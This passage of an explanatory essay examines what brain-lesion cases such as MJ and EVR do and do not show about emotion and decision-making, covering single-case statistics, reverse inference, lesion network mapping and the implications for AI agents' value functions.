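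Much like EVR, MJ had great difficulty weighing up options, and could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. But his mood and motivation were normal, and he could be quite emotional. He could lose his temper over very little, stay angry for up to an hour, and then wonder why he had been so upset. He seemed to have less empathy than most people, so he may have lost some kinds of feeling. Still, his case suggests that someone can be badly indecisive without a general loss of emotion.

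### The game MJ won

Manohar and colleagues gave MJ a game in which players choose between a red and a blue square 160 times. Each color has either a 70 or a 30 percent chance of winning, independent of the other color's chance. These chances can change every 8 or 16 rounds, and players have to work them out from the results. After choosing a color, the player bets £1, £2, £5, £10 or £20 on it and wins or loses that amount.

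A £20 bet on a color with a 70 percent chance earns £8 on average (0.7 × £20 − 0.3 × £20). The same bet on a color with a 30 percent chance loses £8 on average. Sometimes both colors are bad and the best choice is to bet £1 on either, so a good player has to judge whether the better color is worth a large bet.

MJ won £114, more than anyone else in the study. The 33 healthy people averaged £13.97, with a standard deviation of £40.60, and 16 patients with frontal damage on only one side averaged £8.24.

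Manohar and colleagues attribute MJ's success to his bets, because he did not choose colors significantly better than other players. Betting more overall does not explain his success either, since the patients with one-sided damage bet about as much as he did. MJ won far more on his high bets than on his low ones, while most players won no more on their high bets. After a win, he tended to raise his bet if he stayed with the same color, and this tendency was stronger in him than in any other player.

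Healthy players chose the size of their bets less well than MJ did. They tended to repeat their previous bet size, even when they had switched colors. They also bet less when the other color seemed good too, although a bet on red pays the same whatever blue would have done. MJ's bets depended less on his previous bet and more on how likely his chosen color was to win, but the other color influenced him about as much as it influenced them.

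The 16 patients with one-sided damage were also less influenced by their previous bets, and the other color hardly affected their bets. Manohar and colleagues call this more rational, and suggest that the vmPFC normally brings in information about context that is sometimes unhelpful. But these patients earned no more than healthy people. They bet more overall, but didn't match their bets much better to their chances of winning.

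MJ may have done better than the other patients because his damage was on both sides, but other differences might also explain it. The center of his damage was about three centimeters further forward than theirs and more than two centimeters lower. Their damage came from burst blood vessels, while his came from a blow to the head, which can also cause widespread damage too small for a scan to show. He had also had 29 years to adapt.

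### How unusual his score was

The simplest way to compare MJ with the healthy players is to count how many standard deviations he was above their average:

z = (114 − 13.97) / 40.6 = 2.46

The paper reports 2.49, probably because it used unrounded figures. If healthy people's winnings follow a bell curve with exactly this average and standard deviation, about 0.7 percent of them would win at least as much as MJ did.

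But 33 people provide only an estimate of what healthy people in general would win. By chance, their average might be too low or their scores too close together, and either would make MJ look more unusual than he is. In 1998, Crawford and Howell popularized a test among neuropsychologists that allows for this. Rittmo and McIntosh (2021), in the *singcar vignette*, a guide to their software for comparing single patients with control groups, give the formula as:

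t = (x − mean) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, s is the controls' standard deviation and n is the number of controls. The square root allows for error in the controls' average. Researchers then compare the result with a t distribution, which has thicker tails than a bell curve, to allow for error in the standard deviation. For MJ:

t = (114 − 13.97) / (40.6 × √(34 / 33)) = 2.43

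This means that about 1 percent of healthy people would win as much as he did, using 32 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of controls). The correction makes little difference with 33 controls, but with only five controls who had the same average and standard deviation, the estimate would rise to about 4.4 percent.

The correction matters more for the comparison between MJ and the 16 patients with one-sided damage. Manohar and colleagues report a *p* value of .035, below the usual limit of .05 for statistical significance. Crawford and Howell's test gives about .058, just above it. The .05 limit is arbitrary, but the evidence that MJ did better than these patients is a little weaker than the paper suggests.

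Both calculations assume that winnings follow a bell curve. A cruder check avoids that assumption. If MJ were another healthy player, he would have a 1 in 34 chance, or about 3 percent, of winning more than the 33 others. So he seems unusual, but not extraordinarily unusual.

Luck also makes MJ's score harder to interpret. Someone who bets £5 on each of 160 rounds, with an even chance of winning each, will typically finish about £63 up or down (£5 × √160). Larger bets make the total vary more, and MJ bet more than most of the healthy players. Crawford and Howell's test assumes that his score would vary only as much as theirs, so it probably makes his £114 look slightly more impressive than it was. He played only once, so there is no second total to compare it with.

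The finding about MJ's previous bets has a different weakness. The analysis behind it pooled thousands of rounds and allowed for differences in how much healthy people bet overall, but not in how strongly their previous bet influenced them. It can therefore show that MJ differed from the average healthy player, but not that few healthy players were like him.

### Deficits that a test can miss

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. When researchers compare two groups, they can usually increase the power by testing more people. With one patient, adding controls soon stops helping, because it only improves the estimate of what is normal, and the patient is still a single observation.

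Suppose that healthy people average 100 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, and that brain damage lowers a person's score by 30 points, which is a large effect. Rittmo and McIntosh calculate that a study with 16 controls has only a 58 percent chance of detecting it, even if the researchers look only for unusually low scores. With unlimited controls, the chance would still be about 64 percent.

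Comparing one patient with a control group can miss a real deficit because healthy people differ so much. A score has to be below about 75 to fall in the lowest 5 percent. A woman who would have scored 110 before her injury might now score 80, which is low but not abnormal, and if nobody tested her before the injury, the comparison won't reveal her loss. About 36 percent of people start high enough to lose 30 points and still score above 75. McIntosh points out in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology* that researchers have worried much more about false alarms than about missing real deficits.

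MJ's normal score on the IGT is therefore weak evidence that his injury did not affect his playing, since he might have been an excellent player before it. Low power also weakens the claim that he won through his bets and not his choices. He won 57 percent of his rounds, compared with 52 percent for healthy people, and the difference was not statistically significant. But over 160 rounds, a player who always bet £5 would finish about £110 ahead by winning 57 percent of them, and only about £30 ahead by winning 52 percent. Good choices or good luck may therefore explain more of MJ's winnings than the paper suggests. The way he adjusted his bets is better evidence of his skill at betting.

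Showing a dissociation is harder still, because researchers have to show that the gap between a patient's scores on two tests is itself unusual. An abnormal score on one test and a normal score on the other are not enough, since one may be just below the limit and the other just above it. Rittmo and McIntosh give the example of DF, a woman whose brain damage left her unable to recognize shapes by sight. They used data on an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Compared with 28 controls, DF was unusually resistant to the illusion when she judged size by sight (*p* = .048), and her score was unremarkable when she judged it by touch. A gap as large as hers would not be unusual in healthy people (*p* = .32), so the two results do not establish a dissociation.

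This does not cast doubt on EVR's good intelligence scores, which were far from the limit. But it is a reason to be careful with descriptions such as "normal on tests but unable to decide", because researchers have no score for daily life to compare with a control group's. For example, nobody timed a group of healthy people choosing from MJ's menu.

### How patients become well known

EVR and MJ came to researchers' attention because something had gone wrong in their lives. Researchers are less likely to hear about people with similar damage but no such trouble, which makes vmPFC damage look more harmful than it is on average.

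Selective publication can also make an injury's effect look larger than it is. Suppose again that an injury lowers scores by 30 points, but researchers publish only abnormally low scores. The average published score would then be about 61 instead of 70. The injury would seem to lower scores by about 39 points, even though every published score was accurate.

Selection can also make an effect appear where there is none. If 50 patients played MJ's game and none of their injuries had changed their gambling, each might still have a 1 percent chance of winning as much as he did. There would then be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them would win that much. An honest paper about that one patient could still mislead its readers. There is no sign that Manohar and colleagues picked MJ for his winnings, since his rare lesions were reason enough to study him. But they had not registered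 their analyses in advance, and they compared him with other people on many measures, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

People also choose which cases to retell. Someone who knew only about MJ's £114 could argue that AI agents would make better decisions without anything like a vmPFC. That would be a bad argument, but like the one based on the man with the socks, it takes one striking fact about one patient and leaves out the rest of his life.

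### Groups that complicate the story

Damasio's own group helped show that patients like EVR sometimes make better decisions than healthy people. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion. Eight had damage to both sides of the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes, which overlaps with the vmPFC. The others had damage to the amygdala or to areas that sense the body. All 15 had done badly on the IGT.

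Each person started with $20 and made 20 decisions about whether to keep a dollar or invest it. The experimenter tossed a coin for each invested dollar, and the person either lost it or got back $2.50. Investing a dollar returned $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to invest every time. The 15 patients invested in 83.7 percent of rounds, compared with 57.6 percent for 19 healthy people and 60.7 percent for seven patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. After losing a toss, healthy people invested only 40.5 percent of the time, while the 15 patients invested 85.2 percent of the time, close to their overall rate.

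The patients finished with an average of $25.70, compared with $22.80 for healthy people. The patients invested in 83.7 percent of rounds, which should produce $24.19 on average, and healthy people invested in 57.6 percent, which should produce $22.88. The patients' better strategy therefore explains about $1.31 of the $2.90 difference, and the rest was luck. How often each group invested is a more reliable result than how much it earned.

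Shiv and colleagues think that healthy people reacted emotionally to losses and became too cautious. This fits the results, but they did not measure anyone's feelings during the game. The patients may simply have liked taking risks, which would have cost them money if the bets had been bad. The game also differs from the IGT. Players knew the odds of the coin toss, so they could safely ignore earlier results, whereas in the IGT earlier results are the only way to find out which decks of cards are good.

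The results are therefore compatible with the somatic marker hypothesis, which allows that emotions can mislead people, but harder to reconcile with the simpler claim that less emotion means worse decisions. Volz and Hertwig (2016) argue that emotions are not inherently rational or irrational, and that their value depends on how well they fit the environment. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), Shiv stressed that people with such brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

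Other group studies give reason to doubt that these patients have lost their emotions at all. Schneider and Koenigs describe a 2011 study by Gillihan and colleagues, who used laboratory procedures to put patients with vmPFC damage into different moods. The patients reported normal emotional responses and said they had more negative feelings in general.

Earlier work had found the opposite. Patients in one study reported sharp decreases in negative emotions, and Vietnam veterans with vmPFC damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans. They reported as much fatigue and poor sleep as the others, but much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness. These findings may not contradict one another. A person can lose some negative feelings in daily life and still respond normally when an experimenter tries to change their mood, and patients can also misjudge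 how they feel.

Small differences in the location of the damage may matter too. In one experiment, patients felt less regret than healthy people after learning that a gamble they had turned down would have paid more. In a later gambling study, one group of patients felt regret normally. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that the damage in the first experiment's patients extended further toward the sides of the frontal lobes. Patients in the later study with damage in that outer area also had impaired regret.

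### The case for studying single patients

That disagreement about regret illustrates one of the main arguments for studying patients one at a time. The psychologists Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart have long defended single-case studies because brain damage differs from person to person. Two patients with the same diagnosis and damage in roughly the same place may have lost different abilities, so the average of their scores may not describe either of them.

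MJ's winnings show how easily this can happen. If Manohar and colleagues had grouped him with the 16 other patients, the group's average would have been (16 × £8.24 + £114) / 17 = £14.46. The healthy people averaged £13.97. Comparing the two averages would have hidden the study's most interesting result and suggested that frontal damage had no effect on winnings.

A larger group would not solve this problem if its members still differed in ways that mattered. Caramazza argued that researchers can't know beforehand which patients belong together. They have to test each one thoroughly to find out, and by then they have already done a series of single-case studies.

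Defenders also point out that one clear case can refute a universal claim, as EVR's case refuted the idea that an intelligent person must be able to run his own life. This is true however rare the patient is and however doctors found him. MJ is good evidence against the claim that everyone with vmPFC damage on both sides fails the IGT, although someone defending that claim could reply that enough of his vmPFC survived for him to pass.

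But the case has to be clear, and a single score seldom makes it clear. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend giving several tasks that measure the same ability, on more than one occasion. By that standard, EVR's poor play on the IGT, which he repeated over several months, is better established than MJ's £114. Group research on rare patients can also be informative. *Are Difficult-To-Study Populations too Difficult to Study in a Reliable Way?* reports that meta-analyses in clinical neuropsychology often produce unbiased estimates from small studies. Those estimates depend on small studies with unremarkable results being published too, and the pooled IGT studies gave some reason to doubt that they always are.

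It is also much easier to refute a universal claim than to establish one. "People need emotion to decide well" is a universal claim, and EVR is only one person who fits it. Caramazza and Coltheart would answer that healthy minds share the same basic design, so a patient can reveal something about everyone. That assumption is reasonable for abilities such as reading words or recognizing faces, where healthy adults mostly succeed in similar ways. It is less safe for decisions about money, where healthy people differ so widely that many play the IGT like patients. To refute the claim about emotion, researchers would need someone who feels nothing and still decides well. MJ does not qualify, because he has tempers that last an hour and takes half an hour to choose from a menu.

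## From brain damage to a claim about function

Even a large deficit, measured many times in a patient like EVR, doesn't show which mental process the patient has lost. People who cite such patients usually draw two conclusions at once. The first is that people need the vmPFC to choose well, because people with damage to it choose badly. The second is that these patients choose badly because they have lost a particular mental process, such as emotion. The first conclusion can be right even if the second is wrong. Only the second could help anyone decide what to build into an AI agent, since no agent has a vmPFC.

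### What damage shows about a region

Lesions can support the first conclusion. Researchers can now switch off some brain areas briefly, but Avinash Vaidya and colleagues argue in *Lesion Studies in Contemporary Neuroscience* (2019) that permanent lesions provide different information, which scientists need to test theories of the brain rigorously. A brief disruption may show what an area was contributing at that moment. If a problem lasts for years, as EVR's did, the rest of the brain has evidently not taken over the damaged area's function.

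Lesion studies are still not proper experiments, because nobody assigns tumors and strokes at random. Siddiqi (2022) proposes placing brain-mapping studies along a continuum by the strength of their causal evidence. A lesion study should rank above a scan of healthy people on such a scale, but its exact place would depend on how the researchers found their patients and whom they compared them with.

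It also matters whether "need" means that a brain area helps with a task or that the task is impossible without it. Textbook accounts of vision treat an area called MT as essential for seeing motion, a claim first based on a single patient. *Reply* (Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte, 2025), a response to critics of the researchers' study of 307 stroke patients, reports that nine of the patients had damage to MT and that five of those nine saw motion normally. Of the 25 patients who had trouble seeing motion, 21 had no damage to MT.

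Lugtmeijer and colleagues concluded that MT is not essential. Griffis and Boes replied that the study had too little statistical power and should have tested MT directly instead of searching the whole brain. The counts support both sides to some extent. If all 307 patients took the motion test, 44 percent of those with MT damage had trouble with it (4 of 9), compared with 7 percent of the rest (21 of 298). Trouble was therefore about six times as common among patients with MT damage, but most of them had none. Some of them may have kept enough of the area to pass the test.

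The vmPFC looks similar, since damage there lowers average scores on the Iowa Gambling Task but patients such as MJ can still pass.

The choice of analysis can also influence which brain area researchers link to a deficit. *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses*, a simulation study based on scans of 959 stroke survivors, reports that results can vary substantially with the analysis settings. So a map of the areas linked to a deficit is more convincing if several reasonable methods produce similar maps.

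### Reasoning back to a mental process

The second conclusion is harder to justify. Psychologists call it reverse inference, a term that Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, applied to brain scans. Researchers would see activity in an area that earlier studies had found active during some mental process, and conclude that the process was taking place. This doesn't follow, because other processes may activate the area too. Poldrack points out that inferences from behavior have the same limitation. A patient who decides badly may have lost emotion or something else that people need in order to decide.

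The inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that a patient lost emotion or that he lost another function. Then:

P(emotion | bad decisions) = P(bad decisions | emotion) × P(emotion) / [P(bad decisions | emotion) × P(emotion) + P(bad decisions | other) × P(other)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(emotion) is the probability, before anyone considers his decisions, that he lost emotion. P(bad decisions | emotion) is the probability that he would decide badly if he had lost emotion.

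The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. A researcher thinks the two possibilities equally likely at first, so each has a probability of 0.5. People who lose emotion have a 0.8 chance of deciding badly, and people who lose the other function have a 0.6 chance. The researcher then learns that the patient does decide badly:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57

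Learning about the patient's ruined life has raised the researcher's confidence only from 50 to 57 percent. If people who lost the other function had just a 10 percent chance of deciding badly, it would have risen to 0.40 / 0.45, or 89 percent.

Showing that losing emotion always leads to bad decisions would help much less. Raising 0.8 to 1.0 in the first calculation gives only 0.63. Someone who wants to blame lost emotion therefore has to show that other kinds of loss rarely lead to bad decisions, and collecting more cases of unemotional people who decide badly won't do that.

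Poldrack tried the calculation on a database of 3,222 comparisons from brain-scanning studies. He chose a spot near Broca's area, which is known for its role in language. That spot was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons involving language (19 percent) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8 percent), so activity there was about 2.3 times as likely when the task involved language. If the probability that someone was using language was 0.5 beforehand, seeing that activity would raise it to 0.69.

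This ratio is called a Bayes factor. By one convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and more than 10 is strong. The two invented examples have factors of 1.3 and 8, so neither is strong evidence.

The result also depends on the size of the area. Poldrack got a factor of 4.5 with a cube 4 millimeters wide but only 1.7 with one 40 millimeters wide, presumably because a larger area takes part in more kinds of task. If lesions work the same way, a large one like EVR's is an especially poor guide to which process the patient lost.

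The philosopher Edouard Machery answered some of these worries in *In Defense of Reverse Inference* (2014). He argued that researchers should use such evidence to compare specific hypotheses by asking which one makes the result more likely. This comparison doesn't require a brain area to serve only one process, or researchers to agree on how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. On this view, a result can favor one hypothesis over another without showing that the favored one is true.

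This is a sensible way to treat the patients, but it doesn't always favor the emotional explanation. Fellows and Farah found that people with vmPFC damage played the gambling task about as well as healthy people once the losing decks no longer looked good at the start. Suppose normal play in that version had a probability of 0.2 if the patients lacked emotional signals and 0.8 if they had trouble with reversal learning. The result would then favor reversal learning by four to one. A researcher who had given the emotional explanation a probability of 0.57, with reversal learning as the only alternative, would lower it to 0.25. These figures are also invented, and a defender of somatic markers would choose others.

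### Other functions that suffer

There are more than two possibilities, because damage to the vmPFC impairs many abilities. Schneider and Koenigs review studies that found problems with each of the following:

- Comparing values. Fellows and Farah (2007) asked patients to choose between pairs of famous people, foods or colors, and the patients had trouble keeping their preferences consistent.
- Reversal learning. Tsuchida and colleagues (2010) used two decks with different chances of winning. Patients were worse than other people at learning which deck was better, and worse at switching when the decks changed places.
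- Imagining the future. When Fellows and Farah (2005) asked patients about events that might happen in their lives, the patients thought of events closer to the present than other people did.
- Generating options. Peters and colleagues (2017) described awkward situations, such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill that the person couldn't pay. Patients came up with fewer workable solutions.

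Any of these impairments could ruin someone's finances. A man who can't picture his life five years from now may put his savings into a bad partnership, even if he feels strongly about losing money. Someone else who can't compare values consistently may spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents.

These findings are about groups, so a particular patient may not have every problem. EVR did well when Saver asked him for options, so difficulty generating options probably doesn't explain his failures. The changes in his life, unlike a laboratory test, didn't isolate any of the other impairments.

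In *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, Kumaran, Warren and Tranel (2015) add another function to the list. They compared 11 patients who had this damage with 11 healthy people and 11 people with brain damage elsewhere. Participants chose between two patterns, one that usually won points and one that usually lost them. In some rounds they learned from the results of their own choices. In others they could learn only by watching the wins and losses of a computer that chose at random.

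The patients learned fairly well from their own results, even though the good pattern sometimes became the bad one. But seeing the computer's results influenced their choices less than it influenced other people's. Someone with this problem might fail to learn from a neighbor's bankruptcy. The result also fits poorly with a general difficulty in reversal learning, so that explanation has exceptions too.

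A defender of the emotional explanation can reply that a single deficit explains the whole list. Imagined futures and other people's losses may fail to influence patients because they evoke no feeling. Schneider and Koenigs consider a similar explanation for another finding. Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. Patients with vmPFC damage show this tendency more strongly, perhaps because a possible outcome evokes less feeling in them than a certain one.

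That reply is reasonable, but anyone who gives it has to explain why some decisions are unaffected. In a 2011 study by Camille and colleagues, patients had trouble learning which of two decks won money, but could learn which of two hand movements did. If they lacked the emotional signals that mark an option as good or bad, they should have had trouble with both. The defender could say that another part of the brain supplies these signals for movements. That may be true, but it would again make the vmPFC's job narrower than Damasio proposed.

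### Deficits that occur together

Damasio relied partly on the fact that his patients had lost both emotion and good judgment, but the same damage may have destroyed two separate systems that were next to each other in the brain.

In the vmPFC, neighboring functions can be very close. Zhang, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Value Representation and Inhibition of Inappropriate Affective Response during Reversal Learning*, scanned 18 healthy people while they learned that one colored square sometimes came with money and another never did. Then the squares swapped roles. If the vmPFC represents reward, it should respond less to the first color after the swap. If it suppresses outdated expectations, it should respond more.

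Zhang and colleagues found that activity in an upper part of the region rose with the size of the reward, while a lower part responded more to the color that no longer brought a reward. They also cite two earlier meta-analyses, one on reward value and one on calming negative emotions, whose main locations are only about 13 millimeters apart. A scan can't prove that either part is necessary. But a surgeon removing a large tumor could easily damage both, and if they do different jobs, the patient would have two problems, neither of which caused the other.

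Studying more patients helps only up to a point. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021) note in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* that one patient may have two deficits because neighboring areas were damaged, but that a systematic link across many patients might point to a shared mechanism. However, strokes follow the blood vessels and meningiomas tend to grow in certain places. If the same two areas are usually damaged together, their functions will fail together in many patients even without a shared mechanism.

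Patients who are impaired in one ability but not the other are more informative. If one patient fails task A and passes task B, the tasks may depend on different processes, but A may just be harder and so more sensitive to any damage. A second patient who passes A and fails B makes this explanation unlikely. Neuropsychologists call the combination a double dissociation. Camille and colleagues found one. People with damage to part of the anterior cingulate, further up the middle of the frontal lobes, had trouble learning about movements but not about objects.

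To separate emotion from decision-making in this way, researchers would need one person who feels normally but decides badly, and another who feels almost nothing but decides well. RMB, who failed the gambling task but reacted normally to emotional pictures, may be an example of the first. There is no clear example of the second. This could be because people need emotion to decide well, but it could also be because the two systems are so close together that damage seldom spares just one, or because people who feel little and live sensibly rarely see a neurologist.

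Even a double dissociation can mislead. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut examined an artificial neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read words through their meanings. One set of connections mapped spelling to a rough meaning, and a "clean-up" circuit then adjusted the result toward the meaning of a known word. Damage to the first set mostly impaired the network's reading of abstract words. Severe damage to the clean-up circuit mostly impaired its reading of concrete words, which had richer meanings in the network and so benefited more from the adjustment.

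A researcher who saw only the scores might have concluded that the network had one part for abstract words and another for concrete words. In fact, every word used both sets of connections. The researcher could have correctly inferred from the scores that the two sets did different jobs, but would have been wrong about what those jobs were. Plaut also warned against relying on the most extreme cases, because lesions of the same kind varied in their effects.

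Studies of human patients give a similar reason for caution. Reports of single cases describe people who can't read but still recognize faces, and people with the opposite problem. Rice and colleagues therefore recruited 64 people based on where their strokes were, regardless of symptoms, and tested them. Most had trouble with words, objects and faces alike, or with none of them. Only a minority had a selective problem, and it was always with words.

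People with a selective problem recognizing faces may still exist, since 64 patients are too few to rule out a rare condition and the study covered strokes in only one artery. But if researchers had started with this group instead of the famous cases, they would have had much less reason to think the brain handles words and faces separately. EVR, whom Damasio considered an especially pure example of his condition, may have influenced theories about emotion in the same way.

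### Untidy lesions

The label "vmPFC damage" also covers quite different lesions. Of Kumaran and colleagues' 11 patients, five had had a meningioma removed, one had had surgery for tangled blood vessels, three had had bleeding around the brain, and two had had strokes. The team could measure the damage in ten of them. In the nine with damage to the gyrus rectus, a strip along the inner underside of the frontal lobe, the lesions covered a little over half of it on average. In eight of the ten, the damage also reached the outer part of the underside, which researchers usually don't count as vmPFC. Differences in damage to that outer part may explain the disagreement over whether such patients feel regret.

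The cause of the damage matters because it affects how much time the brain has to adapt. A meningioma usually grows over years, whereas a stroke kills tissue within hours. *Sensorimotor network functional connectivity, proprioception, and visuomotor function in youth* (Carlson, 2026) describes a study of 69 young people who had one of two kinds of stroke around birth and 43 who had neither. Those whose strokes came from a blocked artery had weaker links between areas that control movement than those whose strokes involved veins. Carlson suggests that the kind of injury influences how the brain reorganizes. The two kinds of stroke also happen at different stages of development, so timing may explain part of the difference. An adult's brain may adapt less.

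The brain can begin to reorganize soon after a disruption. idw's *Studie* (2026), a press release from a German science news service, describes an experiment in which researchers disrupted a language region. People responded more slowly, and distant regions involved in control became more active. A patient tested years after an injury therefore has a brain that has changed in response to it. His behavior shows what that changed brain can do, which may be more or less than a healthy brain could do without the damaged part. For example, if he has learned to make decisions by listing every consideration, his slowness may come from this way of coping rather than directly from the damage.

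### Lesion network mapping

Lesions also affect tissue they don't touch, because they sever connections. EVR lost many of the connections in his right frontal lobe, so some of his problems may have come from areas that looked healthy on a scan but no longer received the right signals.

Lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, tries to account for this. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain, then use scans of about 1,000 healthy people to find other areas where activity normally rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location. They then combine the maps from all patients with the same symptom. If lesions in very different places are all linked to one network, disrupting that network may cause the symptom.

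More than 200 studies have discussed or used the method, and several clinical trials rely on it to choose where to stimulate patients' brains. In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that it has a basic flaw. They showed that the whole procedure comes close to a simple calculation:

map = Σ (M × C)

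C is a table of how strongly each area of a healthy brain is linked to every other area. M records which areas each patient's lesion covers. Multiplying them selects the rows for the damaged areas, and Σ means adding those rows together.

The table of links between brain areas is the same whatever symptom the patients have. If their lesions are spread widely enough, the sum starts to look like the total for the whole table, which mainly shows which areas have the strongest links overall. Similarly, if you asked 20 people in a small town to name their friends, the most popular residents would probably top the list whether you chose people who have migraines or people who smoke.

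Van den Heuvel and colleagues reexamined 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled those totals. The maps for addiction, migraine and stuttering were very similar. In several cases, moving the lesions to random places produced almost the same map. Where they had the original lesion data, a few basic features of the healthy brain's connections explained an average of 93 percent of the variation within the maps.

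The developers didn't accept that this flaw invalidated the method. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Aaron Boes, one of the critics in the dispute about MT, called the results striking but said researchers could address the problem with well-matched comparison groups. Luca Cocchi, who worked on the critique, thought the method was "probably not salvageable."

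Voyles Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalyzed their own data and concluded their maps were specific to particular conditions. They said the critics had left out the tests that separate one condition from another. Van den Heuvel doubted that extra tests could fix a method that always draws on the same table. František Váša, a neuroscientist who has not used the method in his own work, thought the truth was somewhere between the two positions.

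A later study supports that middle position. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their size, shape and overlap. They then kept only the parts of the real map that were stronger than random placement would produce. Parts of the map remained for vision problems (40 lesions), amnesia (43) and stuttering (20). The vision map included the visual cortex, as one would expect. Nothing remained for migraine, for 100 artificial lesions, or for 100 real lesions from patients with various conditions.

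So the method can find real networks, but many published maps need checking. The migraine map may have failed because it was wrong or because 11 lesions were too few. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had been more pessimistic after a similar check, in which 70 of 78 maps did no better than random lesions.

None of this undermines the evidence that the vmPFC contributes to decisions, which comes from comparing people with and without damage there. But it does make it harder to use a network map to answer doubts about severed connections. Even an accurate map would have limits. Hirabayashi (2026) points out in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that the method can't determine which part of a network causes a symptom, or whether a treatment should make that part more or less active. Hirabayashi proposes first testing such networks in animals, because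 researchers can switch particular cells and pathways on or off in them. That could identify the circuit behind bad decisions, but researchers would still have to work out whether the circuit's job was to produce emotion, compare values or do something else.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Researchers can rarely check such conclusions, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, which engineers do understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of its roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

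Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. Each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needs at that point and another doesn't. No transistor is devoted to a game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some were devoted to Donkey Kong.

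Donkey Kong couldn't start without those transistors, but it would be a mistake to conclude that their function was to run Donkey Kong. People can make the same mistake with ablation, which means removing parts of a language model to see what changes.

A chip is in some ways an unfairly hard test for lesion methods. It can't reorganize itself after damage, and a single transistor is more like a tiny part of a brain cell than like a region the size of the vmPFC. Jonas and Kording also recorded only whether a game started. Neuropsychologists give patients many different tasks, and testing the damaged chip on addition might have revealed what some of the transistors did.

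EVR's jobs, marriages and investments each required many abilities at once, so his failures at them could show that he had lost something important, but not what it was. The reordered decks changed only whether players had to give up an early preference, so they came closer to testing a single operation.

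## From a human brain to an artificial agent

Suppose that all the doubts about EVR and the card game were unfounded, and people really do need emotion to decide well. Three conclusions about AI would still be possible:

- An artificial agent needs emotion too, meaning feelings or something very like them.
- It needs something that does the job emotion does in people, such as a running estimate of how well things are going. This could be a number that nobody feels.
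- It needs neither, because it can decide well in some other way, for example by checking far more options than a person could.

Sutskever's comparison between emotions and value functions fits the second conclusion best, while Mowshowitz's view is closer to the third. No patient can settle which is right, because if people need emotion to decide well, a man who loses it will decide badly whatever is true of machines. His bad decisions are equally likely under all three conclusions, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1.

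### Losing a part and never having it

For decades, drivers steered cars without power assistance, because engineers had geared the steering so that drivers turned the wheel further but with less force. Most cars now have a pump or an electric motor that helps the driver turn the front wheels. If it fails, the car is harder to steer than those older cars were, because its designers counted on that help. Someone who had seen only such breakdowns might think nobody could steer a car without power assistance.

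The rest of EVR's brain had developed alongside the missing tissue for 35 years, in a species that had evolved with it for much longer. His case can show that a human brain works badly after losing this part, but not that a mind designed without such a part would work badly, because its designers could arrange everything else differently.

A system that never had a part won't necessarily make up for its absence. A car built without a power steering pump is as hard to steer as one whose pump has failed. So it matters whether an AI agent has another way to do what emotion does for people, and that depends on what emotion does.

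### The value function in symbols

Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually define the value function along these lines:

V(s) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here s is the agent's current situation and r_t is the reward it gets t steps later. The discount γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Σ adds up the discounted rewards, and E averages that sum over everything that might happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does.

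Suppose a program writes a report in three steps and earns 10 points for the third step but nothing for the first two. If γ is 0.9, the value of its starting point is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If half of its reports fail and earn nothing, the value is 4.05.

The program doesn't know these values at first. One way to learn them is the temporal-difference update, which adjusts an estimate after every step:

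V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The new situation is s′, the reward for the step is r, and α (alpha) controls how far the estimate moves. The brackets contain the difference between what the program can now expect and what it expected a moment ago. If the program starts with every estimate at zero, α is 0.5 and every report succeeds, the estimates develop like this:

| | Before step 1 | Before step 2 | Before step 3 |
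|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 report | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After 2 reports | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After 3 reports | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After very many reports | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The first report changes only the last estimate, to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. During the second report, the estimate before step 2 rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. Step 2 earned no points, but it led to a situation whose estimate had already risen to 5.

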